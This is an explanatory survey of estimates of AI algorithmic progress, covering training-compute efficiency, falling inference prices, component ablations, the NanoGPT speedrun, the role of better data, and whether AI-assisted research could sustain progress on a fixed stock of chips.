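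In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues measured progress on their common scale of capability instead of by loss. In three families of Llama models, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39 units. Among the best models not distilled from others, capability rose by 0.30 units a year beyond what extra compute explained. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take 10^(0.30/0.39) times as much, so software progress was about 6-fold a year.

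The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate the value of compute. The first gives 5-fold a year, Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With their margins of error, the three estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute than the others, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to software. The team found this suspicious but had no strong reason to leave that family out.

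Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to Ho's guide, they estimated that better software reduces the compute needed for a given capability about 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2- to 40-fold.

All these formulas give software the credit for whatever improvement compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. An analyst who undervalues compute will therefore overestimate software progress, and the reverse. (The formulas also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may not be true.)

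### Developers are not equally good

In the 2024 formula, the quality of a model's software depends only on its release date, as if Anthropic, xAI and a university all had equally good methods in any given month. Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong, because developers decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

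The error could be in either direction. If the developers with the most text also have the best methods, their models will have a lower loss for both reasons. An analyst who cannot see the difference in methods will credit the whole reduction to the text, which overstates the value of text and understates software progress.

Or perhaps good methods reduce the need for data. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic can release the leading model with a modest amount of data, while xAI cannot match it even with a massive amount. If Anthropic only wants to be ahead, it has no reason to use more. An analyst who compares the two companies will conclude that extra data does almost nothing and that the improvement in models over the years must therefore come from software, which overstates software progress.

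Whitfill thinks the direction of the bias is hard to know but finds some evidence that progress is overestimated. In experiments that avoid this bias by keeping the method fixed, the exponent for text, β, is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress in using text is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, 2.7-fold a year would shrink to about 12% a year, and software would be improving more slowly than chips.

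The factor of nine is only a first guess. Ho and colleagues attributed their low exponent to the size of the models in their data, and Whitfill accepts that the two results could differ for many reasons. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes, a true rate of progress of 45% a year, and made-up differences in quality between developers. The method's estimate was only 16.5% a year when better developers tended to use more text (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). These errors are a factor of two or three, much less than nine, but their size depends on how much Whitfill assumed that developers differ.

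Researchers could avoid the problem by running an experiment that assigns methods or amounts of compute at random. They could also look for events that changed some developers' compute but not their methods, such as a delayed delivery of chips. Ho, who led both of the earlier studies, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The 2025 estimate is less affected by this problem because it measures the value of compute by comparing models that one developer trained in the same way. Mertens and colleagues addressed it by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. After allowing for those differences, they found that progress shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

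Even that figure is uncertain. In the results, all the shared progress had happened by the first half of 2024. Among the ten major developers alone, the reduction was only about 2.2-fold over the whole period, which could easily be chance. The results also exclude reasoning models, probably the most important advance of late 2024.

### Scher's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher applied the direct method to models released from 2023 to 2025 and measured capability by a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold of 5, 10, 15 points and so on, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with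 less training compute than any earlier model.

The slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

One reader objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high numbers. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach some level, the next developer to get there will seem to have made a huge advance. For example, Grok 3 was the first in the data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, although algorithms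 had not become ten times better in that week.

Scher ran the analysis again without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Without Grok 3, the slope at 45 points was still about 3,000-fold a year. The reader accepted that the original objection was wrong but pointed out that removing one or two models should not change an average that much. The reader argued that a method that produces slopes from 2-fold to 30,000-fold is too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter.

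Scher left out OpenAI's o1 because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used. The model probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made the slope at that level less steep.

By the end, Scher and the reader had similar predictions. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall 20-fold in a year, and the reader predicted about 13-fold. They agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress.

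### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher estimates the rate of *catching up*, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. The estimate does not cover the effect of better software on the best models.

Catching up is easier than leading because, once a strong model exists, other developers can distil it or use it to write training text. They also know that the goal is possible and may know roughly how the leader got there. Mertens and colleagues tracked the compute used by the smallest training run to reach a low score, 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guesses. It fell 50-fold among major developers, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it, and Minitron's compute figure doesn't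 include the larger model's training.

Progress at the frontier is much harder to measure, because no older model has reached the newest capabilities. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes a similar problem with the cost of running them. The lowest spending at which two models reach a score can be compared only if both can reach it. Measuring how much software has advanced the frontier since GPT-4 would require training a far larger model with the methods of 2023, which would be very expensive and serve no commercial purpose. Researchers instead train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

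A rough calculation suggests that software progress at the frontier is well below 57-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. If the leading models' compute grew fivefold a year, as it has on average since 2020, it would account for 10.5 of the 14 points. The other 3.5 would amount to software progress of only 1.7-fold a year. If compute did not grow, software would account for all 14 points, which would amount to 8.6-fold progress a year. Both estimates would be higher if ten times the compute adds fewer than 15 points.

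The main estimates for training are:

| Estimate | Data | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Fixed level | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Formula | 2.7-fold | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks on one scale | Formula | 6-fold | 1–50 (across Llama families) |
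| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Length of tasks completed | Formula | 3-fold | 2–40 (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | Fixed levels | 16- to 57-fold | 2–200 (80%, around a judgement of 20) |
| Anson Ho (2026) | All of the above except the first | Judgement | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |

Ho's figure of 10-fold covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho admits that it might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning".

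The other language-model estimates handle post-training poorly. The 2024 estimate leaves it out. Later ones use test scores that benefit from post-training, but developers rarely disclose how much compute it took, so the recorded compute is mostly for pre-training. Compute that a developer moves from pre-training to reinforcement learning can therefore look like a reduction in the compute needed. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most models in the data, which would make this error small, but Grok 4 is an exception. The only yearly rate Ho found for post-training alone was an informal, unexplained guess of 3-fold from Anthropic.

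Benchmarks can exaggerate progress too. Developers tune new models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training text. The Intelligence Index also includes tasks that involve using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Ho thinks this is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of high estimates, because models that improve on tests usually improve at other things as well.

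### The falling price of running a model

A model that takes less compute to train isn't necessarily cheaper to run. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months after the first and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens of reasoning before each answer at a similar price per token.

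Researchers who ignore how many tokens a model uses therefore find very large price falls. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given score had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged for them at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before, and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell:

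| Test | Fall in price per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 |
| Practice problems for AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32 |

The last result comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes rising prices. Overall, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the best scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell 1.7-fold. In a newer estimate for Epoch AI, from September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye put the fall at 13-fold a year.

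Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers accept smaller profits. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to cost. On the science questions, their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. The corresponding factor for the mathematics problems was 3.3.

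That result depends on which models are included. Across all downloadable models, not just those that were the best value, the price of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which cheaper chips would fully explain. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers design many models for speed or other skills, so one shouldn't expect them all to get cheaper on a particular test.

The 3-fold figure is close to some estimates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it beside the 2024 training estimate and a guess of about 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites rates of 3.2-fold for running models and 2.7-fold for pre-training. These numbers measure different things, so their agreement supports the 3-fold figure less than it seems to. For instance, training a small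 model on extra text reduces the compute needed for running but increases the compute needed for training.

People who always use the best model have not benefited from these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models grew larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the improvement over time on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per question, while extra spending contributed much less on the mathematics and programming tests.

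## Whether the savings come from new algorithms, better data or larger scale

Yearly rates of software progress don't show where the savings came from. Anson Ho, in the guide for Epoch AI, gives a reason to doubt that new algorithms produced them all. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, are both transformers. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the differences in their design seem too small to explain that gain.

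Ho considers two explanations. One is that developers now have much better training data. The other is that some algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so an old invention can keep adding to measured progress for years.

### Testing inventions one at a time

The most detailed attempt to trace the savings to particular inventions is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues. It covers 2012 to 2023, a period over which Ho's 2024 formula implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000. (The team has since revised its results. An earlier version explained a gain of 6,930 over these years, and the current one explains 3,360.)

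In a series of ablation experiments, researchers started with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

| Modern component | Older alternative | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
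| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the adjustments | Older schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

These savings don't multiply when the changes are combined. When the team restored four old components at once, training took 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate results would have given 3.55 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before transformers. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

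Gundlach and colleagues compare swapping one component at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so this method exaggerates how much each invention contributed. Researchers who propose an invention also tend to report larger gains than those who later compare several.

The team used other people's results to estimate the savings from changes it did not test: a factor of 2 from mixtures of experts, 3 from better datasets and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76, which is still 290 times too small to explain a gain of 22,000.

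### How an old idea can produce new savings

The ablations used only about 10^15 FLOP per model, so they could not reveal savings that grow with scale.

Suppose that reducible loss (the part above the floor in the Chinchilla formula) falls in proportion to C^−0.10 with an old method and C^−0.15 with a new one, where C is training compute. Both methods give a reducible loss of 0.4 at 10^20 FLOP, which we call C0.

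| Reducible loss | Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10^26 | 10^24 | 100 |

To match an old-method run of size C, the new method needs an amount of compute N that satisfies

(N/C0)^−0.15 = (C/C0)^−0.10

so N = C0 × (C/C0)^(2/3), and the gain is

C/N = (C/C0)^(1/3)

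When C is a thousand times C0, the gain is 10. If C grows fourfold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, each year, even if nobody invents a new method. An analyst who assumes that each method saves the same proportion at every size will mistake this growth for a steady stream of inventions.

The gain over the old method grows faster if we measure it against the compute of a developer who has switched to the new method. If the compute used in that developer's runs grows fourfold a year, the gain doubles every year.

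The measured rate also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. The efficiency gain over LSTMs rises about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, which means no progress. Even a correct forecast of the 63% trend would therefore not show whether next year's methods will beat this year's.

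### LSTMs, transformers and a faulty rule

To look for savings of this kind, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on text from the web. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and the largest transformer about 29 million. The team fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

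loss = 1.9 + A × C^−α

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017 components, and 0.093 for a modern one. Switching to transformers therefore made loss fall faster with compute, while the later components hardly changed the exponent. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in a modern transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4.

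The other large saving came from correcting a faulty rule for dividing compute between model size and text, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text, whereas the Chinchilla formula recommends a model 2.9 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. As compute grew, developers who followed Kaplan's rule therefore trained models that were increasingly too large for their text.

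Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving from the original Chinchilla formula without training any models. Their equation gives a saving of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 18-fold at 10^24 FLOP. The corrected Chinchilla fit would reduce the saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to about 2.3-fold.

The team extended its results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where a trend line for notable models stood in 2023. (GPT-4 used about 1,500 times as much.)

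| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes tested or estimated | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the total. That total amounts to about 2.1-fold progress a year, and the 22,000 from Ho's formula is 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small inventions or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

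The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude, and over that range small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction would still account for most of the total.

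Nobody trains LSTMs with 10^22 FLOP, so we don't know whether the line stays straight that far. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have done the same for LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Earlier evidence on the scaling exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in translation between transformers and designs that combined the two.

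Some evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They treated the saving from mixtures of experts as a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the saving grows with compute, although their estimates differ widely, from 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one to 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP in the other.

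Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale when they made their 2025 estimate. In the guide, Ho gives considerable weight to the *Origin* experiments but points out that they can't explain why models improved a great deal in 2025, when training compute hardly grew. A saving that appears only in larger runs should have stopped growing that year.

### The race to train a small GPT-2

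A public contest gives cleaner evidence about progress at a fixed model size. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a web dataset. Contestants may change almost anything except the data.

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
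| November 2024 | 7.2 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81 seconds |

Training became 33 times faster in two years, or nearly six times faster each year. The early times come from the contest's log, which is copied in Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, and the 2025 times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates a much lower rate of about 1.6-fold a year. The starting program was essentially GPT-2's 2019 design with faster code, so Gundlach spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years to 2026. Counting from 2019 is sensible for inventions such as rotary encoding, which researchers had published before the contest began. But other gains came from new inventions such as Muon, an optimiser (a rule for adjusting parameters) that contestants introduced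 in October 2024, cutting the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The 1.6-fold rate is therefore a long-run average, and progress since 2024 has been faster.

Almost all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. Gundlach estimates that better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. The early log fits this. By the time the record had fallen to 7.8 minutes, training was 5.8 times faster than at the start and used 5.9 times less text. (The starting code was already fast, so there was little left to gain from speeding it up.)

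Gundlach notes that 1.6-fold a year is very close to the 1.58-fold that the *Origin* experiments imply for runs of 10^18 FLOP. The match is partly a coincidence, because the *Origin* figure includes the switch to transformers, which happened before GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the contest's average rate implies 6.8-fold. The experiments probably missed some useful inventions, and some of the contest's tricks probably work only on small models.

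djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how hard the remaining gains are to find. Three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training slower or worse. The one that worked removes from each attention result the part that repeats what the model already has about the current token. Each part of the attention mechanism learns how much to remove. This let the students cut the schedule from 1,440 training steps to 1,410 and saved 0.6 seconds.

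Some of the students' failed ideas may work at a larger scale. Several newer optimisers keep long-running averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, but training in this contest ends before then. The students thought these optimisers might set a record in the contest for a larger model.

Methods that win the contest on a small model may also help less with larger ones. The contest's organiser, Keller Jordan, applied the October 2024 method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, for $233, compared with $576 using the standard program. This 2.5-fold saving is somewhat smaller than the one the method achieved on the small model. METR (2026) warns that results from a model with 124 million parameters may be a poor guide to models with more than 100 billion, and that the 77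 records set by March 2026 exclude failed attempts.

### The case for better data

Neither the contest nor the *Origin* ablations measured gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025), who has worked on language models, thinks better data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 learned from more text, including much mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that AI models had written to teach the skills benchmarks measure.

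Millidge compares the older model to a child from the jungle taking an exam, and the newer one to a child whose parents have prepared it for that exam since birth. The prepared child does much better, though both have the same natural ability. Llama 2, the older model, probably knows more about things that aren't tested, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

Developers also spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, at about $1 billion each. Their customers pay for doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and model answers, and for imitation websites used to train AI agents.

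This is suggestive, but Millidge admits having no detailed evidence. Companies would spend billions on data if it improved their models at all, so the spending doesn't show that data mattered more than algorithms. Qwen3 also differs from Llama 2 in both the amount of training and the kind of text. Millidge therefore proposed an experiment that trains old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

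For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) chose a public dataset and a public recipe for building and training a model for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from GPT-2's recipe to the 2025 one reduced it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

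As in the ablations, the gains overlapped. When Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the data, the total gain was only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold.

This result is consistent with the *Origin* experiments. Patel and Han started with a transformer and found the best balance of model size and text for every combination, so their experiment did not measure the two changes that account for most of the 3,360-fold total. They also measured test scores, whereas *Origin* measured loss. Training on mathematics exercises can greatly improve a model's mathematics without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia text. In the discussion *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a member of the *Origin* team stresses that their results concern loss and do not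 show how much data has contributed to capabilities.

Patel and Han's experiment was small, so it probably attributes more of the savings to better data than a large experiment would. A small model can hold little, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, while a large one can learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering text helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements to model recipes stop large runs from failing or exhausting the chips' memory, so they save nothing in a small run that would have succeeded anyway.

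Gundlach partly answers Millidge using attempts to recreate GPT-2. OpenAI probably trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, many of them repeats. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched its score on the HellaSwag benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took fewer than 10 billion. Better text seems to have cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of 3 to 10.

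But OpenAI had gone over the same text about ten times, while Karpathy used each page once and struck a better balance between model size and amount of text. OpenAI could have achieved part of the saving just by collecting more pages of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, was worth 2- to 4-fold. A comparison of datasets cited in *Origin* gives similar numbers, since most of the older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other, though the claimed gain for the comparison's own new collection was 10-fold. Gundlach finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath.

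The case that the savings come from better data is also stronger if "data" includes the output of other models. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a language model that learned to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Developers can also have a strong model write explanations and exercises for training, as Microsoft did for its small Phi models.

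In comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argued that distillation can keep helping after developers first adopt it, because the models being imitated keep improving. One developer might distil last year's best model into a model with 100 billion parameters. A year later, another could distil a better model and get the same performance with 40 billion. Byrnes thinks this explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. It can't explain all of the measured progress in training, since some high estimates come from data that leaves out models known to be distilled.

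Outsiders often can't tell whether savings come from better data or better methods. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a sign that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, and either explanation could be right. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by the whole field and developers' own methods contributed about equally to shrinking the smallest training runs that reach a low MMLU-Pro score, but each of those categories mixes data with algorithms, so this finding doesn't separate the two either.

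Even with full information, people would disagree about how to classify some improvements, such as using an AI model to write training text or a program to choose which web pages to keep. Some of Byrnes's commenters count these as better algorithms, while Byrnes counts them as better data.

### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By early 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat could train a model that did as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, in three hours on eight H100s. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold fall might break down as follows:

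| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Tuning the program to its hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Byrnes roughly guesses that, on a log scale, data accounts for about a third of the fall in cost and algorithms for a quarter. He uses the guess to show that the fall is compatible with modest progress in algorithms, and he didn't measure the factors separately.

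Each TPU device cost $8 an hour and had a rated speed of about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, while each of nanochat's H100s cost about $3 an hour and was rated at 10^15 FLOP/s. A dollar therefore bought about six times as much rated computing power on the H100s, which matches Byrnes's figure. That leaves a factor of nearly 100 to be explained by fewer operations and better use of the chips.

How that 100 divides depends on how many times OpenAI went over GPT-2's training text, a number it has not published. Estimates range from about 10 passes to 20 or more. According to documentation on Mintlify, a nanochat run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds, which is about 49% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed.

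| | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training compute (FLOP) | 9.6 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Utilisation | 12% | 24% |
| Gain from fewer operations | 22-fold | 44-fold |
| Gain from better use of the chips | 4.2-fold | 2.1-fold |

Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, which fits 20 passes well. With 10 passes, he would be giving them almost twice as much credit as they deserve. (Ord's higher figure for GPT-2's compute, 4 × 10^21 FLOP, would leave no gain from better use of the chips.)

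These totals can't show how much of the gain came from algorithms and how much from data. The best evidence on that is Patel and Han's experiment, which also began with GPT-2's recipe and a copy of its dataset. They found a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes and a 12-fold gain from data, close to Byrnes's 5 and 8, though they used less compute and different tests. The combined gain they measured was 15-fold, well below his 40.

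## Whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun always use eight H100s, but developers made most other software progress while adding chips every year. Nobody knows how much of that progress depended on the extra chips. The question matters more now that AI systems do part of the research. If the number of chips stopped growing, AI systems might still find better algorithms, which would make the next systems better at finding algorithms, and so on. Or they might have too few chips to test many of their ideas.

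### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this loop to speed up by itself, with no extra people, data or chips:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each factor is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%:

- The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become with more research effort, which combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and experimental compute.
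- The effect of capability on research is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is how much AI improves when the same training compute goes further.

Good ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing for efficiency to rise at a steady rate. If the product is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than that steady rate requires, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless the developer adds people or chips. (Another version of the condition lets AI's revenue pay for more chips, which makes acceleration easier, but the hardware is then no longer fixed.)

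Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because the compute needed for a given capability was falling about threefold a year while research staff and chips were growing about threefold. They estimate that ten times the compute adds about 15 ECI points, so algorithms must become roughly 15% more efficient to add one point. For progress to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

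They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. With this figure, the three factors multiply to a little under 0.6.

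The 9% may be too high. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, and making people faster increases research effort less than it increases their own output, because research also needs compute. But the 9% is averaged over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff now informally put their gain at about 12-fold. If the rise from 4-fold to 12-fold took fewer than about seven ECI points, each point made them more than 15% more productive.

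The return to research is just as uncertain. It depends on two growth rates, and the first row of this table has the ones that Cunningham and colleagues assume:

| Software progress per year | Growth in research effort per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

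If software progress is tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, 9% would be more than enough, and progress could already be sustaining itself. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is too rough to show whether developers have crossed the threshold.

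Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose the computing power used in training divides equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster, and less with new model designs. The gains from faster code in particular have a low limit. The result could be what they call a growth spurt, which ends when the part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

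### When algorithms outrun training compute

The calibration assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If the gains are scale-dependent, a developer without more training compute may be unable to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in an appendix:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T stays at 100. As A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling T to 200 would raise capability to 40,000.

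In this model, AI systems could take over all the research and discover superb algorithms, and capability would still stall until more chips arrived.

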